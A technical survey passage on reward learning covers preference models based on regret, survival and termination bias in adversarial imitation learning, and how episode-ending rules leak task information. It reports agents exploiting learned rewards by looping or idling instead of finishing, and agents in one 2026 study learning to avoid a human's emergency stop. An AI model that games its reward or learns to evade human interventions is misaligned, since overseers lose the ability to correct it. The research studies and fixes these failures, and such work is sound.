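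In the grid at −1 per step, a square d steps from the goal has V* = −d. A clip that starts four steps away and moves two steps closer has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. A clip that starts two steps away and moves two steps farther away has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. The usual formula predicts an even split, but the regret model applies the same logistic function to the difference in regret and predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

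When outcomes depend partly on chance, the model adds up how much worse each chosen action was, on average, than the best one available. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

A constant does not cancel out of this formula, because it can change what the best play is. Suppose an agent is one step from the goal, with γ = 0.9, and people compare a clip of it stepping into the goal with a clip of it stepping away. With a reward of −1 per step, stepping in has no regret and stepping away has a regret of 1.71, so the model predicts that 85% of people prefer stepping in. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the best play is to stay out forever, for a return of 10. Stepping in now has a regret of 9 and stepping away has none, so the model predicts that almost nobody prefers stepping in. People's answers would therefore show which reward is right,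 even though the two clips have the same length.

Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general. With infinite data, the fitted reward must reproduce every preference the true reward produces, so both rank all clips in the same order of regret. A clip's regret is never negative, and it is zero only if every action in the clip is optimal. The clips with the lowest regret are therefore exactly those with no mistakes, and they show which actions are optimal in each state. Because both rewards rank the same clips lowest in regret, they have the same optimal policies. The proof holds even if raters make no random errors and the discount factor is unknown.

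The theorem guarantees only that the best policies are right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that knowing every optimal action still leaves many possible rewards that rank the other policies differently, except in a task with one state and two actions. This matters when an agent is unlikely to find the best policy, because its reward may rank the wrong policy second.

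The regret model also makes demanding assumptions about raters. It assumes that they recognise optimal play, which is hard without expertise in the task, that they judge decisions by their quality even when luck produced a different outcome, and that their errors follow the logistic curve. In the van experiment, where Knox and colleagues had deliberately made the best route hard to see, the regret model's average prediction error was still only 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. A model that could weight the parts of the formula separately reached 0.55, and it gave the value of the starting position only about half the weight that the regret model does. People's judgments therefore seem closer to regret than to summed reward, but they do not match either exactly.

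The regret model scored 0.999 on the comparisons that had produced a score of −12.7. This is its best result for the question of offsets, because it needed no clips with early endings. It is harder to use, though, because the program has to estimate the best possible play under each reward it considers, which takes a lot of computation in a large task. A wrong assumption about how people answer also does more harm with the regret model. When Knox and colleagues generated artificial answers from one model and fitted them with the other, fitting the regret model to answers based on summed reward gave worse results than the reverse.

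Later work tries to assume less about what raters know. *SP3O* (2026) argues that raters need not know how the task would unfold under the best policy, and assumes only that they understand what happens under the policy they are evaluating. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models raters as adding the rewards in a clip to the value they believe its final state has, even if that belief is wrong. It proves that if two rewards both fit all of a rater's choices under this model, one must be a scaled copy of the other plus a constant. That result alone does not settle whether an agent should end an episode, because it does not determine the constant.

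*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training raters and designing the screens they use so that their answers fit a chosen preference model. If this made people reliably judge by summed reward, comparisons of clips of different lengths would give the right constant without the regret model.

### Fitting the wrong model to the right answers

Most programs are written as if people judge by summed reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a program learns if people actually judge by regret. It learns an estimate of each action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available in the same state. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. In the grid, the advantages are 0 and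 −2, the same as the learned rewards in the earlier example.

Using exact advantages as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged at any discount factor, because no policy can collect more than 0 in total and an agent that always takes a best action collects exactly 0. The agent also learns faster, because it can identify the best action from the immediate reward alone. Knox and colleagues suggest that this is why the usual method works as well as it does, even though it describes people badly.

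But the program learns the advantages only approximately, and the data again do not determine their constant. The size of the tolerable error depends on the task. In the grid without discounting, the agent gains by looping only once the constant exceeds 1. In a task where the best policy is to continue forever, the rewards on the best circuit total exactly 0, so if every reward is even slightly too low, the agent does better to end the episode.

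Knox and colleagues tried to reduce the error by adding clips that continue into the absorbing state, where the reward is 0. Across 30 randomly generated grids, this moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, and more data moved it closer still, but it never reached 0. The added clips greatly improved agents that used the learned values as rewards, but made no noticeable difference to agents that chose the action with the highest learned value. This was expected, because adding the same constant to every action's value does not change which action is chosen.

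They then looked for a way to predict when these two kinds of agent would perform differently. Their hypothesis concerns loops, meaning sequences of moves that start and end in the same state. If any loop has a positive total learned reward, an agent that maximises the sum of rewards will never end the episode, since it can repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the episode, because continuing would keep lowering its total reward. Either tendency does harm only when the task requires the opposite.

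They tested this in 1,080 training runs, combining 90 small grids with three amounts of data, two clip lengths, and answers with and without random errors. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and the hypothesis correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The loop with a positive total is the positive circuit that Knox and Stone described for ratings in 2012, but here the rewards are learned from comparisons.

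The two kinds of agent performed alike in the other 1,005 runs, so the mistake was usually harmless on these small grids. Knox and colleagues could not explain what determines the total of the best loop. They warn that training often leaves an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the episode, even with absorbing-state clips in the data. A designer can calculate the loop totals on a small grid after training, but cannot predict them beforehand.

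One could remove the bias by shifting the learned values so that the highest in each state is 0. In 90 small grids, the two kinds of agent performed identically after this shift. Knox and colleagues generally advise against it, because if people do judge by summed reward, shifting each state by a different amount could change which policy is best.

The other option is to skip the sum and always choose the action with the highest learned value. Knox and colleagues argue that chatbot developers already do this in effect, since they train on each reply separately and ignore later turns. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the scores are ordinary rewards, but if they are advantages, they already take those turns into account. However, an advantage is correct only for the situation the raters had in mind. If something blocks the usual route, an agent that follows its learned advantages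 has the same problem as the short-sighted robots, because it has learned which moves people approved of but has no separate record of the goal.

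## Survival bias and termination bias in learning from demonstrations

Demonstrations show when an episode ends, which comparisons of equal-length clips leave out. An expert who walks to the goal in four steps shows that the episode should be short, and one who keeps a robot upright until the time limit shows that it should be long. Adversarial imitation learning can still lose this information. Its classifier scores one step at a time, and the formula that converts those scores into rewards often makes every reward positive, or every reward negative, regardless of the demonstrations.

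### From a classifier to a reward

The best-known version of the method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains a classifier D on equal numbers of steps from the expert and from the agent, where a step is a state together with an action. For each step, D outputs the probability that it came from the expert. If a step makes up a share p_E of the expert's steps and a share p_A of the agent's, the best possible output is

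$$D = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

A step that both take equally often gets 0.5, and a step that only the agent takes gets 0.

Researchers have mainly used three formulas to turn D into a reward:

| D | Positive form: −log(1−D) | Negative form: log D | Sign-changing form: log D − log(1−D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three reward forms increase with D, so they rank single steps in the same order. Adding the positive and negative forms gives the sign-changing form, which is above zero whenever the classifier rates a step as more likely to come from the expert than from the agent.

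The choice of reward form matters even when imitation succeeds. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, D is 0.5 on every step, so the reward is a constant 0.69, −0.69 or 0, depending on the form. The agent may then be able to raise its return by lengthening the episode with the positive form, or by shortening it with the negative form, although either change makes it a worse copy of the expert.

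Descriptions of GAIL still disagree about the sign of the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a reward that grows without limit as D approaches 1, while *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives log D, which never exceeds 0. The definition of D also varies, which adds to the confusion. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that some papers, including the original GAIL paper, define D as the probability that a step is not the expert's.

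### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues show how the positive form can go wrong in a task with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. From the start, the agent can only move to the middle. From the middle, it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to the start. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. An agent that goes back once before finishing takes four steps.

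The move from start to middle makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D = 1/2. The move from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never moves back, so D = 0 for that step. The positive form turns these outputs into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the first two, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, so it does not affect which path is better.) With γ = 0.99, the returns are

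$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 = 1.78$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 = 2.44$$

The agent earns nothing for moving back, but it gets paid a second time for moving to the middle, and it loses almost nothing by reaching the goal two steps later. For the expert's path to be better, the rewards would have to satisfy

$$r(\text{start} \to \text{middle}) < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\; r(\text{middle} \to \text{goal})$$

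At γ = 0.99 the fraction is about 0.02, so the expert's path is better only if the first move's reward is less than a fiftieth of the last move's. The first move's reward is actually 63% of the last move's, so the expert's path is better only if γ is below about 0.73.

Further training does not normally correct this. If the agent never finishes, the final move appears only in the demonstrations, so D approaches 1 for that move and its reward rises. But an agent in the middle state that loops for ever has a discounted return of about 34.5. For the final move's reward to exceed that, the classifier would have to put the probability that the move is the agent's at less than about one in 10<sup>15</sup>. Programs normally cap the reward well before that point to keep training stable.

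Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a condition that doesn't depend on the details of the task. They imagine a perfect classifier that gives a reward R for the expert's action in any state and 0 for any other action. An agent one step from the goal gets R if it finishes. It could instead take a wrong action, then an expert action, then another wrong one, and so on without ever finishing. That gives

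$$0 + \gamma R + 0 + \gamma^3 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Looping is at least as good as finishing if γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds for every γ above 0.618. The length of the expert's path and the size of R both cancel out. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing. The argument assumes that the agent can always recover from a wrong action, so it applies better to moving around a room than to balancing a pole.

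The negative form of the reward never gives the agent a reason to loop, because every step adds a negative reward, but it introduces termination bias. If the agent can end the episode by falling over or driving off the road, this form can teach it to do that.

### Learning a reward for the time after the end

GAIL leaves the absorbing state's reward at zero, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning it from the demonstrations. Giving the absorbing state a reward is equivalent to adding an offset of the opposite sign to every step before the end, so their method in effect learns that offset.

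Their program adds a number to the description of every state. This number is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. The program then edits the recordings of both the expert and the agent. If an episode terminated, it changes the last step to lead into the absorbing state and appends a step from the absorbing state back to itself. It leaves an episode unchanged if only a time limit stopped it.

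The classifier then trains on the absorbing steps along with all the others. If the expert's episodes end and the agent's do not, absorbing steps appear mainly in the expert's data, so D is high and the agent can earn a high reward by finishing. If the agent's robot keeps falling and the expert's never does, D is low. The return from the last real step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r(s_a) + \gamma^2\, r(s_a) + \gamma^3\, r(s_a) + \dots$$

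where r_last is the reward for that step itself and s_a is the absorbing state.

In the three-state task, this correction fixes the positive form without changing its formula. Suppose the agent already copies the expert, so D is 0.5 on every step they share. If the absorbing state gives no reward, the expert's path has a return of 1.38 and a detour back to the start has a return of 2.04, so the agent gains by abandoning the behaviour it has just learned. With the correction, the absorbing state also gives a reward of 0.69 per step. The expert's path then receives 0.69 on every step forever, for a return of 69.3, while the detour misses this reward on one step and has a return of 68.6.

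Because the absorbing state never changes, the infinite sum has a closed form:

$$r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_a)$$

Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly was much less stable than learning the absorbing state's value through repeated updates. This is probably because the classifier's output fluctuates during training, and at γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies every fluctuation in the absorbing reward by 99. Repeated updates spread the same change over many small adjustments.

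They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a particular block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People provided the demonstrations by steering the gripper in virtual reality, so the movements were noisy and sometimes inefficient. With the positive form and no correction, the agent completely failed to copy the expert, even with 600 demonstrations. The corrected algorithm learned quickly. However, its published pseudocode uses the sign-changing form, so the comparison may have changed both the reward formula and the treatment of endings, and either could explain the improvement.

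### Whether a sign-changing reward is enough

Jena and colleagues argue that the sign-changing form solves the problem alone. Their perfect classifier now gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. An agent that alternates between wrong and right actions one step from the goal gets

$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}$$

This is negative for any γ, whereas finishing gives +R. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than copying the expert, because the agent gets −R for its last step instead of +R.

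They also raise three objections to the absorbing-state correction. It requires changing the environment, which may not be possible if the programmer can only use a fixed interface. It may need more practice, because the classifier has to learn an extra reward. Their main objection is that it treats all endings alike. Every episode that terminates leads to the same absorbing state, so the classifier cannot tell from that state whether the agent opened the right door or the wrong one. The step into the ending still has its own reward, but at γ = 0.99 the absorbing state's reward counts 99 times as much. (A separate indicator for each kind of ending would help, if the program can tell which kind occurred.)

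To test this, Jena and colleagues used five small grid tasks. In Empty the agent has to walk to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Only reaching the goal ends those two tasks early. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor there are four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode either way. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The demonstrations were 1,000 short episodes from a trained agent. The table gives the success rates, including two rows in which the classifier was untrained and always output 0.5:

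| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, untrained classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, untrained classifier | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing-state correction | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Sign-changing | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

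The positive form failed almost everywhere, and its episodes always ran to the time limit, which is clear evidence of survival bias. The advantage of the sign-changing form over the negative form is less certain. Each figure comes from 60 test runs, 20 for each of three trained agents, so the difference between 91% and 83% is about five runs. On GoToDoor, though, agents with the negative form had shorter episodes as well as a lower success rate, as one would expect if they sometimes opened the nearest door.

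The correction's 26% on GoToDoor supports the objection about multiple endings, since an agent that opened one of the four doors at random would score about the same. But the correction also reached only 83% on DoorKey, where there is no wrong way to finish. Jena and colleagues suspect that learning the extra reward slowed training. To make the comparison with GAIL fair, they had also rebuilt the method around PPO, which learns only from recent experience. Kostrikov and colleagues had used an algorithm that reuses old experience, so this was not a test of their original method.

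Kostrikov and colleagues had anticipated the argument for sign-changing rewards. They observed that AIRL, an earlier method that used the same formula, gives mostly negative rewards at the start of training. An untrained agent behaves so unlike the expert that the classifier easily recognises its steps. At D = 0.1 the reward is −2.2, so without discounting a robot that falls after 10 steps loses 22 and one that stays up for 100 steps loses 220, and the agent learns to fall sooner. The perfect classifier of Jena and colleagues does not remove this problem, because they compare the expert's path with paths close to it, and a beginner's behaviour is far from the expert's.

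A comparison by Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, supports this concern. Wang trained agents on six standard control tasks with GAIL and PPO, using five demonstrations for each task. On the scale below, scores near 1 mean successful imitation:

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
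| Positive | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Negative | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Sign-changing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In HalfCheetah and Reacher, where episodes have a fixed length, the three forms do equally well, as the formula for reward offsets predicts. In the other four tasks, a robot can end the episode early by falling, and only the positive form works reliably. A robot that keeps falling early also never reaches the states that make up most of the demonstrations, so the classifier can still distinguish its steps from the demonstrated ones and the reward stays negative. In the grid tasks, the pressure to end the episode does less harm because reaching the goal also ends it.

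Termination bias is a tendency that some training algorithms overcome. On BipedalWalker, the sign-changing form did very well when Wang replaced PPO with TD3, the algorithm that Kostrikov and colleagues had used.

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people had imagined. This conclusion is weak because in most of the tasks used, either lasting longer is part of doing well, so a survival bias helps the agent, or episode length is fixed, so the bias has no effect. On Hopper it helps so much that an agent can do fairly well even with an untrained classifier. A better test uses two tasks that call for opposite behaviour, and *DERAIL* (2020) adapts the three-state example to do this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third that ends the episode. The true reward on every step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other.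 An algorithm that always prolongs episodes does well on the first and badly on the second.

Even in tasks that reward survival, a positive offset can be too large. Wang also tried several other reward formulas. Using D itself, which ranges from 0 to 1, worked about as well as the positive form on all six tasks. Using e<sup>D</sup>, which ranges from 1 to 2.7, failed on Ant and scored only 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2d. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 to steps that look nothing like the expert's harmed early learning. The agent then gets most of its reward for staying alive rather than for resembling the expert.

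In the largest study of the absorbing-state correction, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents while randomly varying over 50 design choices. Five of their ten tasks had episodes of variable length, and in all five, longer episodes were associated with better behaviour. Without the correction, the positive form performed much better than the others on these tasks, but this lead disappeared when the correction was applied. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the positive form's success had come from its bias, and they call the correction crucial when episode length can vary. With the correction, the sign-changing form did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, while the positive form did best with human demonstrations.

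Orsini and colleagues did not test tasks like GoToDoor, where the agent has to choose between a right ending and a wrong one, and Jena and colleagues did not test walking robots, which can escape negative rewards early in training by falling. The evidence therefore supports the correction when the only early endings are failures, and the sign-changing form when the task can end at a goal or in other ways. The two also work together, as in the algorithm of Kostrikov and colleagues.

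### Fixing the value of an ending directly

Some later methods do not learn a separate reward. They train a value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, directly on the demonstrations. The implicit reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. One such method, IQ-Learn, set the value of everything after an episode ends to zero, which reintroduced the earlier bias.

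Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, show that a common version of this approach amounts to reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards, a high one for every step in the demonstrations and a low one for every step the agent takes. In their test on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, these were +2 and −2. At γ = 0.99, an agent that collects −2 for ever has a return of −200. If the value after a fall is zero, a step that ends in a fall is worth only −2, so a struggling agent is far better off falling. Al-Hafez and colleagues instead continue the fixed reward after the end:

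$$V(s_a) = \frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

Here r_a is +2 if the ending comes from a demonstration and −2 if it comes from the agent. A fall is then worth −200, the lowest return an episode can have.

Al-Hafez and colleagues trained several agents on Humanoid with different random seeds. With the new rule, the agents learned to walk. Without it, the average value of steps that ended an episode stayed between −2 and −6, and some of the agents failed. In the failed agents, ordinary steps had values close to those of falling, or lower, so the agent had little or no reason to stay up. The researchers found a similar effect in a small navigation task, where a point had to reach a green area without entering a red one that ended the episode. IQ-Learn did not penalise entering the red area enough to reach the goal consistently, while their method solved the task.

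This rule also partly answers the objection about multiple endings, because the program assigns the value of an ending to the step that leads into it. If the expert and the agent both reach the goal by the same step, the training data pull its value towards both +200 and −200, and it settles in between. If only the agent crashes, its data pull the value of crashing to −200, and no expert data offset this. The network has to tell the two kinds of step apart, however, and it may fail when they look similar.

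Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *RAPID* with drones that fly between trees at about 7 metres per second using a depth camera. An episode ended when the drone reached its goal or hit something. With a reward of +2 for the expert's endings and −2 for the agent's, the drone could receive high rewards for endings even when it was dangerously close to an obstacle, and training became unstable. Lowering only the expert's value, to 0, made the drones much better at avoiding obstacles.

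They then compared RAPID with a version of LS-IQ that differed only in how it handled endings. The goal was 60 metres away, and each method made 30 flights on each map. On the map with the fewest trees, the LS-IQ drones averaged 40 metres and the RAPID drones 64. On the densest map, the averages were 19 and 40 metres. This is strong evidence that the treatment of endings matters outside toy problems, although Kim and colleagues both lowered the reward and changed how the value of an ending was computed. They calculated it with the closed formula, while their LS-IQ baseline learned it through repeated updates.

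The RAPID paper reports that the closed formula was more stable, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues found the opposite. The two results are probably compatible. In RAPID, the rewards after an episode ends are fixed, so the formula always gives the same answer, but Kostrikov and colleagues had to apply it to a classifier's changing output.

### Choosing the sign by hand in 2026

Despite these methods, researchers still often choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, on tasks such as threading and making coffee. They first trained a small policy π to copy the demonstrations. The reward for an action was then

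$$r(s,a) = \alpha\left[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\right]$$

where p spreads its probability evenly over all actions and α sets the scale. The reward is positive for actions that the copy considers likely, negative for ones it considers unlikely, and about zero in unfamiliar situations.

This reward can take either sign, but Scherer and colleagues still warn that positive rewards can teach an agent to stay alive and never complete the task. An arm that keeps making expert-like movements near the object collects a positive reward on every step. They therefore subtracted the highest reward in the demonstrations and clipped the result so that every reward was negative. With this method, the success rate on the threading task rose from 14% to 92%, but they did not report how much of the gain came from the shift. Making all rewards negative is safe when success is the only way to end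 an episode, as in their simulated tasks, but it would bring back termination bias if the arm could also end the episode by dropping something.

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) introduced the method and also tested whether an agent could learn from the sign of the reward alone. A positive reward alone was enough for Hopper but not for a two-legged walker, and a negative reward alone was enough for lifting an object but not for fitting a nut onto a peg. An agent can therefore solve an easy task with only the right sign, but it also needs the information in the demonstrations for a harder one.

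*HuMBLE* (2026) makes the opposite adjustment for humanoid robots that learn from recordings of human movement, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step. The stated purpose is to discourage early termination and keep the total offset positive. This suits a robot that should stay on its feet, but it would be the wrong choice for Scherer and colleagues' robot arm.

The sign matters less when a whole episode receives only one reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a classifier to distinguish expert responses from a language model's, and uses log D, the log of the classifier's output, as the reward for the complete response. Length can still affect D, because the number of tokens in the response is one of the classifier's eight features.

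A person who stops an agent during training also creates an ending, and the program must assign a value to it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies agents that start from an existing policy and then learn from a human expert who can press an emergency stop. When the program treated a stop as termination, the agents learned to avoid being stopped even though the added reward was always zero, because the loss of the rewards they would otherwise have collected outweighed everything else. Interventions fell, but so did the success rate, because the agents abandoned the useful behaviour they had started with. The remedy was to treat the stop as truncation and bootstrap, as with a time limit that exists only in training.

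## When the rule for ending episodes does the work of the learned reward

An agent can pass a test of reward learning without having learned a useful reward, because designers choose the rule for ending episodes to suit the task, and the rule may already carry much of the information about the task. CartPole stops when the pole falls, so any positive constant reward teaches the agent to keep the pole up. MountainCar stops when the car reaches the top of the hill, so under any negative constant reward the best policy is to get there quickly. In both tasks, the agent needs only the sign of the reward. The documentation for the imitation library calls this information leakage.

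Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from the sign of the reward alone. They used the positive form of the reward with an untrained GAIL classifier that output 0.5 for every step, so the agent received 0.69 per step until it fell. Without any demonstrations, it scored about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the demonstrated actions, but cloning was at a disadvantage because the researchers had kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. They note that cloning does about as well as GAIL when it has every step.

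A Hopper agent could score about 1,000, a third of expert level, by standing still for the whole episode. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes the hand-written reward as 1 for every step before a fall, plus the forward speed, minus a penalty for effort, and episodes normally stop after 1,000 steps.

### Misleading comparisons

A comparison on Hopper alone favours any method whose rewards are positive. *DERAIL* exposed this problem by testing three implementations of GAIL on two opposite tasks, one in which the agent should prolong the episode and one in which it should end it. Two implementations matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. The third had the opposite bias. A researcher who used only one task would have concluded that some implementations were far better than others.

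The absorbing-state correction removes this unfairness because the agent learns the value of an ending from the demonstrations, but episode endings still leak information about the reward. On Hopper, beginners fall and experts don't, and that difference alone is enough to teach an agent to stay up. The documentation for the imitation library therefore says that the correction only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally.

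Dsouza (2022) takes the other view in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, that the correction stops the leakage. But the experiments show how much an ending rule can reveal about the task. Dsouza trained agents from images to reach goals in small grids and 3D mazes. In one version, the classifier never trained on the demonstrations, so it learned to give a negative reward for everything. Agents with this reward quickly learned the tasks, while ordinary GAIL failed. The uninformative reward stopped working in a grid with lava, where the agent could end the episode by reaching the goal or by touching the lava.

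Dsouza also tried several rewards that stayed constant from the start of training. They failed, possibly because they were poorly tuned or because learning from images is difficult. The failure of a constant reward is therefore weak evidence that an environment has no leak.

### Making every episode the same length

With a fixed horizon, an agent learns nothing from a constant reward. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes for this reason. In their simulated robot tasks, episodes no longer ended when the robot fell. The true reward included a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about from people's answers. In Atari games, the program still restarted the game after a loss but did not tell the agent that an episode had ended. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score, which would have leaked information about the reward.

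The imitation library now raises an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based method on episodes of variable length. Users can override this, and the documentation gives cases where doing so is reasonable. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, knowing that falling is bad helps very little with solving the cube. The companion project, seals, provides versions of common benchmarks without informative endings or visible scores.

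Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, tested the library's algorithms on these versions. The table gives average returns:

| Policy | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −60 | −22 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 2,671 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 2,675 | 722 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 2,631 | 2,673 |

GAIL's results here are much better evidence of learning than a good score on the standard Hopper, because a constant reward could not have produced them. The reason for AIRL's low scores is less clear. Gleave and colleagues point out that AIRL's inventors had not tested it on Walker and had used a modified Ant.

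Fixing the horizon has drawbacks. If a robot falls at step 50 and cannot get up, the remaining 950 steps teach it almost nothing, so training takes longer. In tasks with a goal, as Dsouza mentions, it is unclear what the agent should do after reaching it. And if falling no longer ends the episode, the reward has to discourage it. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* turned Hopper into a task that never ends, and its algorithm did as well as the usual one only after the researchers dropped the constant reward and added a penalty of 500 for each fall. Someone has to choose the size of that penalty, which was 100 for a two-legged walker and 50 for two other robots.

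A fixed horizon also hides any reward offset, so a learned reward can pass the test even though an agent trained on it can loiter in a real task instead of finishing it. Researchers should fix the horizon to test whether a reward model has captured the task, but if they plan to use the reward where episodes can end early, they also have to test it there.

### A score for doing nothing

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown and colleagues (2020) tested learned rewards on an agent that never did anything. For each of several Atari games, they learned from 12 ranked demonstrations. Their method samples many rewards that fit the rankings, which gives an average prediction and a pessimistic one, the fifth percentile. They noticed that better players of Beam Rider, a shooting game, also had longer games, and suspected that the learned reward might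 be slightly positive on every step.

To check, they scored four partly trained agents, A to D, and a policy that never pressed a button:

| Policy in Beam Rider | Average predicted return | Fifth percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weakest) | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| D (strongest) | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

The do-nothing policy survived until the emulator timed out and ranked first by average predicted return. Policy D earned 19 times as much learned reward per step, but the do-nothing policy lasted 34 times as long. A learned reward can be higher per step for good play than for idleness and still total more for idleness over a whole game.

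The fifth percentile exposed the problem in Beam Rider but was less helpful in Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball to break bricks. A policy that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0, slightly above the weakest trained agent. An agent trained on the most probable learned reward had a fifth percentile of −370, although its true score of 401 was by far the best. It played unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the sampled rewards gave it widely different scores. Brown and colleagues then added one game from each of these two policies to the rankings, placing the game with the unreleased ball below all the demonstrations and the good agent's game above them. These two additions were enough to separate long games from good ones. The average prediction for never releasing the ball fell from 41 to −5, and the good agent's fifth percentile rose to 289.

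A related leak affects research on curiosity, in which an agent gets reward for reaching situations it cannot predict. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) tested how well such agents play games without receiving the game's own reward. They point out that a reward of +1 per step while alive is enough for a high score in Breakout. Their curiosity reward was a squared prediction error, which is never negative, so it could also have rewarded agents for staying alive. They therefore hid the end-of-episode signal, so that the algorithm treated death as an ordinary step that led back to the start of the game.

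The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that the start of the game was familiar and so offered little reward. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator. Long episodes therefore don't prove a leak, since the reward itself may give an agent a reason to continue.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in these recordings with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. On Hopper, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and a few did better than agents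 trained on the true reward. The agents trained on wrong rewards also stayed upright longer, although none of those rewards encouraged it.

Part of the explanation is that many offline algorithms are pessimistic. They have no evidence about situations outside their recordings, so they assume those situations are bad. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99, and an algorithm gives everything outside the recordings the lowest possible value, −100. If all recorded rewards are zero, staying within the recordings forever is worth 0, and leaving them after ten steps is worth about −90. If every recorded reward is −0.5, staying is still better, at −50 compared with about −95. This extreme pessimism is equivalent to a reward of −1 per step in the absorbing state, and it can outweigh a wrong sign in the recorded rewards.

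Li and colleagues use the term "survival instinct" for the agent's resulting tendency to stay within the recorded situations. Whether this also keeps a robot on its feet depends on the data. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so in the long ones it stayed up, and in one data set the score is almost proportional to the length. An agent that avoids situations where the data runs out therefore also avoids falling.

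For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the final step of each recording that ended in a fall. Had they kept it, the algorithm could have treated a fall as a true end worth zero, which is better than continuing when all other rewards are negative. Without that step, falling lies outside the recordings, so the algorithm's pessimism about unrecorded outcomes applies to it. The ending rule still accounted for much of the result, but it did so by determining where the recordings stopped.

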